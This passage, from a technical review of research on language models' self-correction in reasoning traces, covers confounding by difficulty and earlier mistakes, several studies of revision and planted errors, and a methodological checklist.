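| Easy | 72 of 80 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Hard | 4 of 20 (20%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All | 76 of 100 (76%) | 43 of 100 (43%) |

Traces with revision are more accurate on both easy and hard questions, yet far less accurate overall. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. It occurs here because four fifths of the traces with revision come from hard questions, while four fifths of the traces without revision come from easy ones, so the bottom row mostly compares hard questions with easy questions. Comparing traces within each level of difficulty and then averaging the differences corrects for this, and gives a benefit of 7.5 points instead of a loss of 33.

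Two levels of difficulty are crude, since some hard questions are much harder than others. A within-question comparison, like the one Feng and colleagues made, controls for difficulty as finely as possible because it compares different responses to the same question.

Comparing traces for the same question still doesn't account for earlier mistakes. Suppose the model writes 200 traces for one question. In 100 of them it makes no early mistake and never revises, and 90 are right. In the other 100 it makes an early mistake. It revises in 50 of these and gets 30 right, and it continues without revising in the other 50 and gets 5 right. Revision has raised the chance of recovering from an early mistake from 10% to 60%. But across all 200 traces, 60% are right with revision (30 of 50) and 63% without (95 of 150), so revision looks slightly harmful.

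The bias can also make revision look more helpful than it is. A model that has found the right answer often checks it several times, as happened in the ARBOR puzzles, and in those cases the success causes the revision.

### A million traces from small models

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro made the largest comparison of this kind. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO, separately on mathematics, cryptic crossword clues, and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to let one car out. Every 50 training steps they saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model at that stage) and gave it the same test questions, eight times each at four temperatures. That produced 723,200 traces. Another 320,000 came from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on mathematics.

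They define a shift as a change of plan announced by a cue such as "wait", and they found one in 6.31% of the traces. Traces with a shift were right 6.6% of the time, compared with 29.0% for the rest.

Much of that contrast comes from Rush Hour. The small model almost never solved a Rush Hour puzzle, but it shifted in 14.3% of its attempts, and these attempts supply about 70% of all the shifted traces in the study. Without them, accuracy is about 22% with a shift and 40% without one. The gap is still wide, but the ratio between the two falls from more than four to less than two.

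To compare each problem only with itself, the researchers fitted a regression with problem fixed effects, which give every problem its own baseline:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = αⱼ + γ · temperature + β · shift

Here *p* is the chance that a trace for problem *j* is right, αⱼ is the baseline for that problem, and "shift" is 1 if the trace contains a shift and 0 otherwise. They then converted β into the average change in *p* shown in the last column of the table.

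| Model and task | Traces with a shift (%) | Right with a shift (%) | Right without (%) | Difference with fixed effects (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2 | 20.1 | 9.6 | +3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.6 | 14.4 | 32.7 | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5 | 28.2 | 66.1 | −8.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.0 | 28.2 | 45.7 | −5.3 |

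The result for crosswords could easily be chance, but the three for mathematics could not. In mathematics the baselines cut the apparent harm by more than half for every model, and for Qwen2.5-7B from 38 points to 8. So most of the raw gap reflects which problems provoke shifts. (Some of the shrinkage may be an artefact of averaging, because on problems that the model always or never solves, the estimated effect of a shift is close to zero.)

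The effect of shifts on accuracy in mathematics is clearly negative, but its size is uncertain. When the researchers analysed each temperature separately for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, controlling for training stage, the loss was 0.3 to 1.1 points at the three lower temperatures and 6.2 at the highest. The combined estimate of 8.3 is larger than all four separate estimates, so it evidently depends on how they set up the regression. They found no sign that shifts become helpful later in training.

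The estimate does not show that a shift lowers accuracy by eight points. A model often abandons its method in response to signs that it is failing, and the fixed effects compare that trace with traces for the same problem in which nothing went wrong. In the second invented example, a revision that helped a great deal still produced a small negative difference. The prompt also limited mathematics responses to 750 tokens, so a model that changed methods halfway had little room to finish the new approach.

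Even after the fixed effects account for the problem, a shift in these models is a warning sign. In the published abstract, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro call shifts "symptoms of unstable inference behavior", which is a fair description. But a shift that signals trouble can also be part of the recovery, and this comparison doesn't show whether it is.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to reasoning models. The study mainly tested ordinary models that had at most 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning and wrote short answers. It also included DeepSeek-R1, but the detector found only five shifts in 1,000 R1 traces, far too few to show anything. Three of the five were in traces with a right answer.

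### Counting "aha" moments

The same study counted the "aha" moments described earlier, in which a change of plan suddenly leads to a solution. Under its definition, the share of right answers must be below δ₁ and the share of traces with a shift below δ₂ at every earlier checkpoint. At the current checkpoint, the gain, P(right | shift) − P(right), must be greater than δ₃.

The standard value for all three thresholds was 0.125. With eight traces per problem, this means that the model had never solved the problem or shifted on it. The researchers also tried looser thresholds. In mathematics, under the settings their search ranked best, at most 0.57% of problem-checkpoint pairs qualified for the small Qwen model.

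The condition on gain is well designed, since it compares traces for the same problem at the same stage of training. But the rarity of aha moments is weaker evidence about insight than it seems. Training raised the model's math accuracy only from 31% to 35%, so few problems could go from never solved to solved. And if about 2% of traces contain a shift, about 84% of sets of eight traces contain none, which automatically counts as "no aha moment".

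The few moments that qualify aren't all impressive either. In each of the five mathematics examples that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro print, only one of the model's eight traces reached the right answer, and it was also the only one with a shift. In one of these examples, the model calculates an angle of −40°, writes that an angle should be positive, and answers 40. In a crossword example, it rejects its first reading of the clue "Shoe liner at home on fish", re-evaluates, and reaches INSOLE. The crossword prompt includes this clue as a worked example, including the failed attempt and the re-evaluation, so the model was probably copying.

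### Asking for a second look

In a comparison of traces with and without a shift, the model chooses when to revise. In the study's other main experiment, the researchers prompted the revision themselves. They let the model answer, then queried it again with the same settings and an added cue, which began "Wait, something is not right" and asked it to rethink step by step. Across 320,000 mathematics traces, the second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong, a net accuracy gain of 8.41 points.

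The table adds the repair and spoilage rates, calculated from the published counts.

| Model and task | First answer right (%) | Second answer right (%) | Wrong answers repaired (%) | Right answers spoiled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 32.2 | 40.6 | 23 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 9.7 | 10.2 | 7 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 55.1 | 61.1 | 34 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 44.2 | 40.0 | 22 | 37 |

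In mathematics, the smallest model was as likely to change a right answer to a wrong one as to correct a wrong one. Its accuracy rose because it started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. A model with the same rates of spoiling and correcting answers that started at 70% accuracy would lose about nine percentage points by revising. Qwen2.5-7B was better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, while Llama was worse and lost 4.2 points.

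Every question went through both passes, so neither difficulty nor the model's tendency to revise more on hard questions can explain the difference. Luck can't explain the large gain in mathematics either. If the second pass were just another attempt like the first, it would have corrected about as many answers as it made wrong, but it corrected more than twice as many.

The experiment lacks a control in which the model makes a second pass without the cue, or with a neutral one such as "solve the problem again". Any second pass gives the model more tokens and another chance to finish its working or put the answer in the required form. The researchers tried two other wordings, but those also suggest that the model's work is wrong. The experiment therefore shows that a second pass with such a cue can help a weak model, but not that the instruction to reconsider caused the improvement. Gains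 in mathematics were larger when the small model had been uncertain, which raises the question of when to ask for a second pass.

The second pass also gives a rough test of whether difficulty explains the link between shifts and errors. On mathematics at the highest temperature, Qwen2.5-7B got 45% of second answers right where the first trace had contained a shift, and 65% where it hadn't. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro take this as further evidence of the link. But we would also expect the gap to persist on a second attempt if the problems that provoke shifts are simply harder.

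### Behavioral Lift

Nyandwi and colleagues got a much more favourable result. They collected 15,282 traces from 15 open-weight models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, eight text-only and seven able to read images. The models answered questions from six benchmarks in mathematics, logic, visual puzzles and general knowledge. GPT-4o checked each trace for nine behaviours, including self-correction.

Their main measure, Behavioral Lift, is the raw difference in accuracy between traces with a behaviour *b* and traces without it:

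Lift(*b*) = P(correct | *b* present) − P(correct | *b* absent)

For text-only models, 71.3% of traces with self-correction were correct, compared with 58.9% of those without, a Lift of +12.4 points. The Lift was +16.5 points for thinking models and +5.5 for the others. For vision-language models, it was +20.1.

Among the other behaviours, testing several hypotheses had a Lift of +1.0 in text-only models, and expressing uncertainty had one of −13.9. The highest values were for applying the right domain knowledge (+80.3) and for confidence that matches the strength of the reasoning (+79.6). Thinking models correct themselves, test hypotheses and express doubt far more often than ordinary models, but these three behaviours had the lowest Lift of the nine in text-only models. The paper's title, *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, refers to this mismatch.

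Lift can be distorted in the same way as the pooled row of the invented example. To remove the effect of difficulty, the group had Qwen3-4B generate eight traces for each of 250 MATH-500 problems. For each problem that had traces both with and without self-correction, they subtracted the accuracy of the traces without it from the accuracy of those with it, then averaged the differences.

| Behaviour | Thinking version (points) | Ordinary version (points) |
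|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | +26.7 | +7.8 |
| Testing hypotheses | +4.8 | +2.8 |
| Expressing uncertainty | +0.6 | −9.4 |

The 95% confidence interval for the effect of self-correction in the thinking version runs from 20.3 to 33.4 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The estimate covers 132 of the 250 problems. On the others, the model corrected itself in either every trace or none, so there was nothing to compare. A similar test on questions with images, using vision-language versions of the model, gave +15.3 points for the thinking version and +6.2 for the ordinary one.

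As Nyandwi and colleagues point out, this comparison controls for the difficulty of the question but not for how well a trace was already going. A trace that is going well may contain a successful correction and end correctly, but it might have done so without the correction. An early slip would bias the estimate in the opposite direction, as in the second invented example, and the two biases don't necessarily cancel.

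The result also seems to conflict with that of Feng and colleagues, who usually found that traces with less review were more often right. But they measured the share of each trace spent on review, while the Lift study records only whether a trace contains at least one correction. A trace with one successful correction and no other rechecking would support both findings.

In a separate test, the group changed the model's behaviour directly through prompts. When the thinking version of Qwen3-4B was instructed to express doubt at every step, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.2% on MATH-500 and from 58.4% to 46.3% on a harder set of mathematics questions. A prompt encouraging well-founded confidence and the use of appropriate knowledge raised the scores to 90.6% and 62.0%. Each prompt changed several behaviours at once, and neither included an instruction to self-correct. Still, the test suggests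 that expressing doubt is not in itself what makes revision useful.

### A judge that knows the answer

The judge in this study had the correct answer to each question when it labelled the trace, so whether the trace succeeded may have affected the labels.

The confidence labels show how serious this could be. When a model is lost and expresses uncertainty, its confidence matches its reasoning, so the judge should mark some wrong traces as well calibrated. In the text-only models, 30.8% of wrong traces expressed uncertainty, but the judge marked only 0.6% of wrong traces as well calibrated. Of the traces it did mark as well calibrated, 99.6% had the right answer. The judge seems to have often treated "well calibrated" as meaning "right".

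Nyandwi and colleagues counter that the judge rarely gave this label to lucky guesses, meaning right answers reached by bad reasoning. This shows that the label doesn't depend only on whether the answer was marked correct. However, the same judge decided which traces were lucky guesses in the same reading, so the two labels aren't independent.

Revealing the outcome to a judge probably biases labels of self-correction less than labels of calibration, because self-correction is easier to see. But a judge told that the trace ended well may still be more likely to label a change as a correction. Agreement between several judges doesn't rule out this bias if they were all given the answer.

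The group also flipped 20% of the labels at random to test how labelling errors affect the results, and the Lift of self-correction in text-only models fell from +12.4 to about +6. Random errors therefore make a behaviour look less important than it is. Only errors that depend on whether the answer was right can inflate its Lift, and a test with random flips can't detect those.

### Revision after a detected mistake

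The most direct way to deal with earlier mistakes is to look only at traces that contain one. For this, Nyandwi and colleagues had the judge mark seven kinds of failure for each type of model, such as an invalid inference or a misread question. They define the Recovery Rate as

Recovery = P(correct | at least one failure).

On MATH-500, thinking models recovered in 40.8% of the traces with a failure, compared with 17.8% for ordinary models. On LogiQA2, a test of logical arguments, ordinary models recovered more often, in 24.5% of such traces compared with 11.1% for thinking models.

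Part of this is a matter of definition, because "lucky guess" is one of the seven failures. A trace with this label always has a right answer, so it counts as a recovery even if the model never noticed or repaired anything. The published figures imply that about 12% of the thinking models' MATH-500 traces were right despite a failure. The judge labelled 7.9% of their traces as lucky guesses, about two thirds of the apparent recoveries. For ordinary models on LogiQA2, the share is closer to nine tenths.

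Among the 4,778 traces with at least one failure, those with self-correction were right 39 percentage points more often than those without. This is the study's strongest evidence for revision, because all the traces compared had gone wrong somewhere. But the judge had read each trace to the end and seen the correct answer before deciding whether the trace contained a failure.

In an invented example, self-correction has no effect, so 70% of traces are right with or without it. Of 1,000 traces, 200 contain a correction (140 right, 60 wrong) and 800 don't (560 right, 240 wrong). The judge finds a failure in every wrong trace. Among right traces, it finds a failure in half of those with a correction, because the correction points to the slip, but in only 5% of those without.

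| Traces with a detected failure | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| With self-correction | 70 | 60 | 54% |
| Without | 28 | 240 | 10% |

The difference of about 43 points comes entirely from how the judge finds failures. There is no evidence that the real judge behaved this way, but the example shows why +39 can't be counted as the effect of correction. A sounder version would have the judge read each trace only up to the revision and decide whether that part contains a mistake.

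### Does the benefit shrink in larger models?

Nyandwi and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL models of different sizes on MathVista, a set of mathematics questions with images. The Lift of self-correction fell from +30.0 points at 2 billion parameters to +14.2 at 4 billion and +5.9 at 32 billion. Over the same range, the thinking version's accuracy advantage over the ordinary one fell from 18.3 points to 1.7.

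The first of these declines is partly another case of Simpson's paradox, because the Lift figures pool the thinking and ordinary versions at each size. At 2 billion parameters, the thinking version corrected itself in 64% of traces and had an accuracy of 72.0%, while the ordinary version did so in 4.7% and had an accuracy of 53.7%. Traces with self-correction therefore come mostly from the more accurate version, which would produce a Lift of about 12 points even if self-correction made no difference within either version. At 32 billion parameters, the two versions are almost equally accurate, and this effect adds only about one point. The Lift still falls once the effect is subtracted at each size, but from roughly 18 points to 5.

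The remaining decline is probably because larger models make fewer mistakes on these questions. The 32-billion-parameter models are right more than 80% of the time, which leaves fewer errors for revision to correct. If so, the benefit should return on harder questions, and there is some evidence that it does. The group also tested seven frontier models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, using only the parts of the responses that users can see. Of the responses with self-correction, 76.3% were right, compared with 62.2% of the others, a Lift of +14.1 points. These figures pool seven models of different ability, so they could be distorted in the same way as the MathVista results.

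### Why the two studies disagree

The two estimates that disagree most both use MATH-500 and compare traces for the same question, so difficulty can't explain the disagreement.

| | d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro | Nyandwi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-1.5B with brief reinforcement learning | Qwen3-4B, thinking version |
| Accuracy | About 32% | About 88% |
| What counts | A change of plan announced by a cue | Any revision or correction of an earlier statement |
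| How common it is on MATH-500 | 2.6% of traces | 54.6% of traces in the four thinking models |
| Judge sees the correct answer | No | Yes |
| Difference in accuracy | −8.3 points | +26.7 points |

The model's training seems to matter a great deal. The ordinary version of Qwen3-4B is the same size as the thinking version and took the same test with the same judge, but it gained less than a third as much from self-correction. An older, smaller and weaker model could therefore plausibly gain little or nothing.

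Much of the remaining disagreement probably comes from using one word for both corrections and changes of method. A model that fixes a sign error has found a specific mistake and knows how to correct it, while a model that abandons a method may only be stuck. In the Lift study, the label closest to a change of method is testing hypotheses, and its within-question result for the thinking model was only +4.8 points. On this reading, corrections help and changes of method are much closer to neutral.

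A revision is also weaker evidence of trouble when the model revises often. If a model announces a change of plan in one trace out of forty, something has probably gone unusually wrong in those traces. If it corrects itself in more than half of its traces, correction is part of how it normally works.

Showing the judge the answer could account for some of the positive result, though it is hard to say how much. Labelling the same traces again with the answer hidden would settle this with little extra work.

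The within-question result of Nyandwi and colleagues is more relevant to reasoning models than the negative result, because it comes from a model trained to write long traces. The effect is probably positive, but the 27-point figure is too uncertain to use as an estimate of how much a correction raises accuracy. The negative result mainly shows that an announced change of plan predicts lower accuracy in a small, briefly trained model. Neither comparison can show what would have happened to the same trace without the revision. That requires an experiment, such as resampling from a fixed point in the trace with and without the revision.

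### A checklist for comparing traces with and without revision

1. **Collect several traces per question,** and compare only traces by the same model for the same question. Eight are enough when half the traces contain a revision. If only 2% do, most sets of eight will contain none, and it takes dozens of traces per question to find both kinds. Report how many questions entered the comparison.
2. **Label the traces without knowing which are right.** If the answer key was visible the first time, label a sample again without it and compare the results.
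3. **Allow for length, but measure it before the revision.** Total length is a poor control because the revision itself makes the trace longer. Report traces that ran out of tokens separately, since a late change of plan may fail only for lack of room.
4. **Allow for earlier mistakes.** Cut each trace just before the revision and have a judge decide, from that part alone, whether it contains an error. Then compare it with traces that contain a similar error at a similar point but carry on without revising.
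5. **Give results by difficulty,** and keep different models and benchmarks apart. Estimate difficulty from a separate set of traces, so that the same lucky or unlucky answer doesn't affect both the difficulty of a question and the result for it.
6. **Keep corrections, rechecks and changes of method apart.** One figure for all revision can hide a large benefit from one kind and a loss from another.

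## Testing whether a model can notice and repair an error

The most direct way to test a revision is to return to the point where the model began it, let the model continue many times, and count how often each kind of continuation succeeds. Other experiments insert a mistake into a trace and test whether the model finds it.

### Success rates before and after a revision

Suppose a model continues 20 times from just before a revision and gets 8 right, then 20 times from just after it and gets 14 right. Its estimated chance of success has risen by 0.30, from 0.40 to 0.70. The standard error of that difference is

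√(0.4 × 0.6/20 + 0.7 × 0.3/20) = 0.15,

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.59. The revision could have been decisive or nearly worthless. With 100 continuations from each point and the same success rates, the standard error falls to 0.07 and the interval narrows to between 0.17 and 0.43.

However precise it is, this rise doesn't measure what revising is worth. Let V(*x*) again be the chance of a right answer from point *x*, and let the model write passage *s* next with probability P(*s* | *x*). The chance of success before the passage is the weighted average of the chances after it:

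V(*x*) = Σ P(*s* | *x*) · V(*x* + *s*)

The probabilities sum to 1, so subtracting V(*x*) from both sides gives

Σ P(*s* | *x*) · [V(*x* + *s*) − V(*x*)] = 0.

The average change is exactly zero, for a brilliant reviser and a hopeless one alike.

Now let ρ be the probability that the next passage is a revision. Write V_R for the average chance of success after passages that revise, and V_N for the average after those that don't. Then V(*x*) = ρV_R + (1 − ρ)V_N, and therefore

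V_R − V(*x*) = (1 − ρ)(V_R − V_N).

The benefit of revising is V_R − V_N, and the before-and-after comparison multiplies it by 1 − ρ. Suppose 0.70 is typical of the model's revisions. If the model revises a quarter of the time at this point (ρ = 0.25), V_N is 0.30 and the benefit is 0.40. If it revises half the time (ρ = 0.50), V_N is 0.10 and the benefit is 0.60. A model that almost always revises would show almost no rise, even if it could never solve the problem without revising.

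The better experiment collects a few hundred continuations from the same point and compares those that revise with those that don't. Because the continuations share the same earlier text and differ only through random sampling, neither a hard question nor an earlier mistake can bias the result. The labels can still bias it if the judge counts a passage as a revision only when the passage identifies an error, which separates checks that found errors from those that didn't. Labeling each passage by its opening words is safer.

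Choosing traces by how they ended also biases the comparison. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026), which estimates V from 128 continuations per point, proves that V rises or stays level on average along traces that end correctly. By the same argument, the average rise equals the variance of V(*x* + *s*) divided by V(*x*). This gives the 18-point rise on correct traces in the earlier example, where a branch moves the chance from 50% to either 80% or 20%. A graph of a correct trace that jumps upward at each "wait" is therefore weak evidence that revising helps.

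### Which sentences change the answer

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, resampled traces one sentence at a time. They chose ten competition problems that a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 solves 25 to 75% of the time, and took one right and one wrong trace for each. For every sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it. From the second set, they used only the continuations whose first sentence differed in meaning from the original. They counted a sentence as important if the distribution of final answers differed greatly between the two sets.

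The traces averaged 144 sentences, so this method needs up to about 29,000 continuations per trace. This is probably why the study has only twenty traces.

Sentences that set out a plan or express doubt, including those that backtrack, changed the final answers more than sentences that recall a fact or do a calculation. When Bogdan and colleagues instead forced an immediate answer after each sentence, calculations had the largest effect. A forced answer changes once the number appears, even if an earlier plan had already made that calculation inevitable.

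One trace shows the difference. The model is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It reasons that five base-16 digits at four binary digits each make 20, but the first 6 needs only three binary digits (110), so the right answer is 19. The chance of success declines from sentence 6 to sentence 12, where the model decides to recheck. It jumps in sentence 13, when the model starts converting the number to decimal. The conversion gives 419,430, which has 19 binary digits. The model notices the conflict with 20, rechecks the arithmetic, and in sentence 66 explains that leading zeros don't count. Forcing an answer at sentence 13 doesn't reveal its importance, because the model has a better plan by then but hasn't yet reached a better answer.

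These scores measure change in either direction, so they can't show whether revision helps. A doubt that leads the model away from a right answer scores as high as one that corrects a wrong one. Bogdan and colleagues also state that they do not formally examine error correction.

*Thought Branches* (2025) addresses another difficulty, which is that a model often generates the same idea again later in the trace after a researcher removes it. A check that the model would have made two sentences later anyway therefore looks unimportant. The paper uses only continuations in which the idea never returns. This measures the value of having the idea at all, but it selects traces by what happened after the cut. A model may never generate the removed check again because the solution is going smoothly, and the check would then look less useful than it is.

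### When the doubt misses the root of the error

In the base-16 trace, the recheck worked because the conversion to decimal didn't rely on the faulty assumption, but many rechecks do rely on the assumption behind the error. An error can also stay hidden until a later step contradicts something, so the first visible problem may be far from its cause, as *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out. The model may then correct only the visible problem. In *FoE*, correcting a later error left the original one in the context, where it kept causing new errors, while correcting the original suppressed them.

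A theorem in *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) gives the extreme case. Suppose a solution takes *n* steps, and reflection reports errors only in the second half while any remain there. The chance of choosing a correct first step stays the same through 2^(*n*/2) failed attempts. For a 20-step solution, that is 1,024 attempts with no improvement in choosing the first step.

*Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often real traces get stuck like this. The study collected 6,000 traces from four models of 4 to 120 billion parameters, on 1,500 mathematics problems that at least one of the models had failed. A program split each trace into paragraphs. An LLM judge, given the correct answer, looked for the earliest wrong commitment, meaning a false assumption, unjustified leap or improper simplification that restricts everything after it, but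 not a minor arithmetic slip. The judge also marked later passages where the model doubted or checked this commitment or its direct consequences, or tried another approach without abandoning the commitment. Two people reviewed 100 of the judge's labels and agreed with 93%.

In a sample of 484 wrong answers, 89% contained a trap of this kind, and the share fell from 93% for the smallest model to 80% for the largest. A high share is expected, because nearly any wrong answer must contain some error that the model didn't repair. It would be more informative to know how often models recover after making a wrong commitment, but that can't be measured from a sample of only wrong answers.

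The group's "escape probability" comes closer to testing whether a model can notice and repair an error. They cut a trace at the passages where the model had questioned the commitment. If there were too few of these, they also cut it at random later points. They let the model continue from these cuts 36 times in total, and the escape probability is the share of continuations that reached the right answer. They then compared three places to restart.

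| Model | Cut at the wrong commitment (%) | Cut at a later doubt or check (%) | Cut at random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 13.9 | 9.5 | 4.7 |
| 8 billion | 16.5 | 10.4 | 7.3 |
| 20 billion | 17.5 | 6.7 | 4.3 |

Removing the commitment worked best for all three models. But more than 80% of those restarts still failed, so most of the difficulty came from the problem or from the model's tendency to repeat the mistake. If the restarts came mainly from failed traces, the selection effect that inflated the gains from removing failed branches also explains part of the gap.

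Chen and colleagues trained a small model to predict where a trace makes the wrong commitment and how likely it is to recover. If recovery looks unlikely, their system cuts the trace before the commitment and starts again from there. Compared with the average of four ordinary attempts, average accuracy on five hard tests rose by 1.7 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, 4.6 for the 8-billion one and 1.5 for the 20-billion one, but fell by 1.4 for the 120-billion one. The restarts increased token use by 31% overall, so the comparison isn't quite even.

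When to restart mattered as much as where. On four of the tests, restarting the 20-billion-parameter model at every detected trap gave 69.1%, below the 71.5% it averaged without restarts. Some of the discarded traces must have been leading to a right answer.

### Planting an error

Real mistakes are hard to study because someone has to find them first. A researcher who plants a mistake knows its position and content, and can give the same one to many models. Two studies planted mistakes to test some of the same models and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

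In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed one of four kinds of text at the start of a trace and let the model continue from it: rambling with no content, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question, or a wrong solution to the right question. The main tests covered distilled versions of R1 with 7 to 70 billion parameters on mathematics, science and coding questions.

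When the researchers showed models the same text and asked whether it was helpful, the larger models recognised unrelated reasoning almost perfectly. All of the models were poor at recognising wrong solutions, even to questions they could solve themselves. They were much worse at recovering from the text than at recognising it. Accuracy fell after every kind of text, and in the worst case a model lost 92% of its original accuracy.

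With unrelated openings cut to a tenth of their full length, larger models did worse than smaller ones, and the smallest was about 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. Yang and colleagues read 30 successes and 30 failures from the 70-billion-parameter model. In 16 of the successes, the model noticed while thinking that it was working on the wrong question. In 28 of the failures, it carried on with the unrelated material. Although 29 of the 30 failures contained at least one moment of reconsideration, the model was checking details of the wrong problem and never compared that problem with the question it had been asked.

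Telling the models to look for mistakes had almost no effect. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the planted text raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points when that text was a wrong solution or full-length reasoning about an altered question. Even then, accuracy was at most about half what the models achieved without any planted text.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, started from each model's own correct trace. They cut it at five points, from 10 to 90% of the way through, and altered the last step or added one. The changes included a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and the opening of an unrelated train of thought. The model then continued eight times. Most of the nine models recovered almost every time, on mathematics, science and logic alike, though the smallest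 did worst and early changes did more damage. The two strongest stayed above 99% even after five planted wrong steps with their own reasoning in between.

| | Yang and colleagues | von Recum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Before the planted text | Nothing | The model's own correct work |
| Amount planted | From a tenth of a train of thought to a complete one | Usually one step |
| Questions | Five standard tests | Only questions that every model had solved |
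| Score | Accuracy | Share of questions with at least five of eight answers right |
| Result | Large losses | Almost full recovery |

The first row probably matters most. An unrelated opening did great damage at the start of a trace but little in the middle, where the model could return to a sound solution it had already begun. The solutions that Yang and colleagues planted also often reach a final answer, so a model that continues from one already has a candidate answer. In the eight-model comparison, over 90% of reflections left the candidate answer unchanged.

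The score also understates some harm. If a planted error lowers the chance of a right answer from 100% to 90%, the model still gets at least five of eight answers right on 99.5% of questions. Even a fall to 75% leaves the score at 89%.

Some of the planted errors, which were written by a language model, may not have been errors. In the example the paper prints, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number *N* gives a number that is 12 less than nine times *N*. The supposedly wrong step amounts to 500 + *N* = 9*N* − 12, which is correct and gives *N* = 64. The false facts look like a better test, since the printed one is plainly untrue and the tested model rejects it at once.

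Both studies suggest that these models can usually recover from one bad step in an otherwise good solution if the problem is within their ability, but can't be relied on to reject a finished line of reasoning that was wrong from the start.

### What doubt does after a planted error

Von Recum and colleagues also examined how the model recovers. In undisturbed traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about the reasoning so far. That share jumped after an intervention and returned to normal within about five sentences, so the model usually dealt with the disturbance right away.

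Rewording the trace so far had the opposite effect. The meaning stayed the same, but the share of doubtful sentences fell to about 8% and remained low as the model continued in the more assured style. This harmless change lowered accuracy more consistently than any of the others, and when made early it shortened traces by about 60% in several models. Doubt may have helped the models answer correctly, but rewording also changes much else about the style, and the shorter traces could have lowered accuracy for other reasons.

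Adding "Wait" after the planted text is a cleaner test, because it changes only one word. On the logic questions, it raised the recovery score by 7 to 21 points after unrelated reasoning, depending on the position, but by no more than about one point after a wrong step or a false fact. The models already recovered from those most of the time, so their scores had little room to rise.

Recovery takes extra tokens. A wrong step lengthened the trace by 9 to 32% in most of the models, and a Wikipedia paragraph lengthened it by 53% or more in all of them. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote about five times as much after a wrong step, but it did the same after a correct step by another model, so the extra length had little to do with the error.

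In another experiment, one model continued a trace that a different model had begun. QwQ-32B scored 97.1% with traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, close to the 99.3% it scored with its own, so it could easily repair a weak beginning. The small model scored 65.3% with its own traces and 67.1% with QwQ's, so good earlier work hardly helped it.

### Mistakes the model made itself

A planted mistake may be easier for a model to notice than a natural one, because it is usually something the model would have been unlikely to write, whereas a natural mistake seemed plausible enough to the model to write.

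*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) varied only whose text an error appeared in. Models often corrected an error in someone else's text but missed it in their own output. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5% and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding "Wait" after the error prompted more corrections, so the models had the knowledge but didn't apply it unprompted. Most of the models in that test were non-reasoning models, and several reasoning models already tended to follow an error with a word like "Wait".

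The recovery rate can be very low for natural mistakes by agents, which carry out a task over many turns. *PivotOPD* (2026) replayed 72 pivotal mistakes eight times each. Before any training for recovery, the model recovered in 48 of the 576 replays, or 8%.

### Noticing, finding and adopting

To repair an error, a model has to notice that something is wrong, find a better idea and then adopt it. A failure at any of these stages could leave the error unrepaired.

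Early studies suggested that much of ordinary language models' trouble with correcting errors came from failing to notice them. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models asked to correct themselves without outside hints often changed right answers to wrong ones. Tyen and colleagues (2024) found that models could fix errors when told where they were, but struggled to find the first error in a chain of reasoning. When von Recum and colleagues repeated the error-finding task with newer models, QwQ-32B found 90.3% of the errors in multistep arithmetic, compared with 44.0% for GPT-4. But reasoning training doesn't guarantee better error-finding. On logical deduction, a 32-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 found 31.4% of the errors, fewer than GPT-4's 40.7%.

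In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) compared models with people. Both answered a question, then saw an earlier answer and could keep or change it. The results were clearest on a four-way multiple-choice task in which they matched an answer to a mathematics problem with the reasoning behind it. People's average accuracy rose from 83.0% to 88.0% when they revised their own answers. The accuracy of five models, of which only DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, changed by between −1.4 and +0.5 percentage points.

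The models noticed errors in a sense, since they were 3 to 21 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. Such revision can still fail to improve accuracy, because the models started with far more right answers than wrong ones, and changing a wrong answer doesn't always correct it.

To test the finding stage separately, the researchers told each model whether its answer was right. A model that dropped its wrong answer and guessed would be correct 33.3% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 repaired 41.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%, while GPT-4o was at 33.4%. Mistral Large and Llama 3.1-405B managed only about 17%. Even with the error pointed out, then, these models were often unable to find the right answer. (The reflection prompts that repaired 43 of 62 known failures gave away the same information, but on problems with no list of options.)

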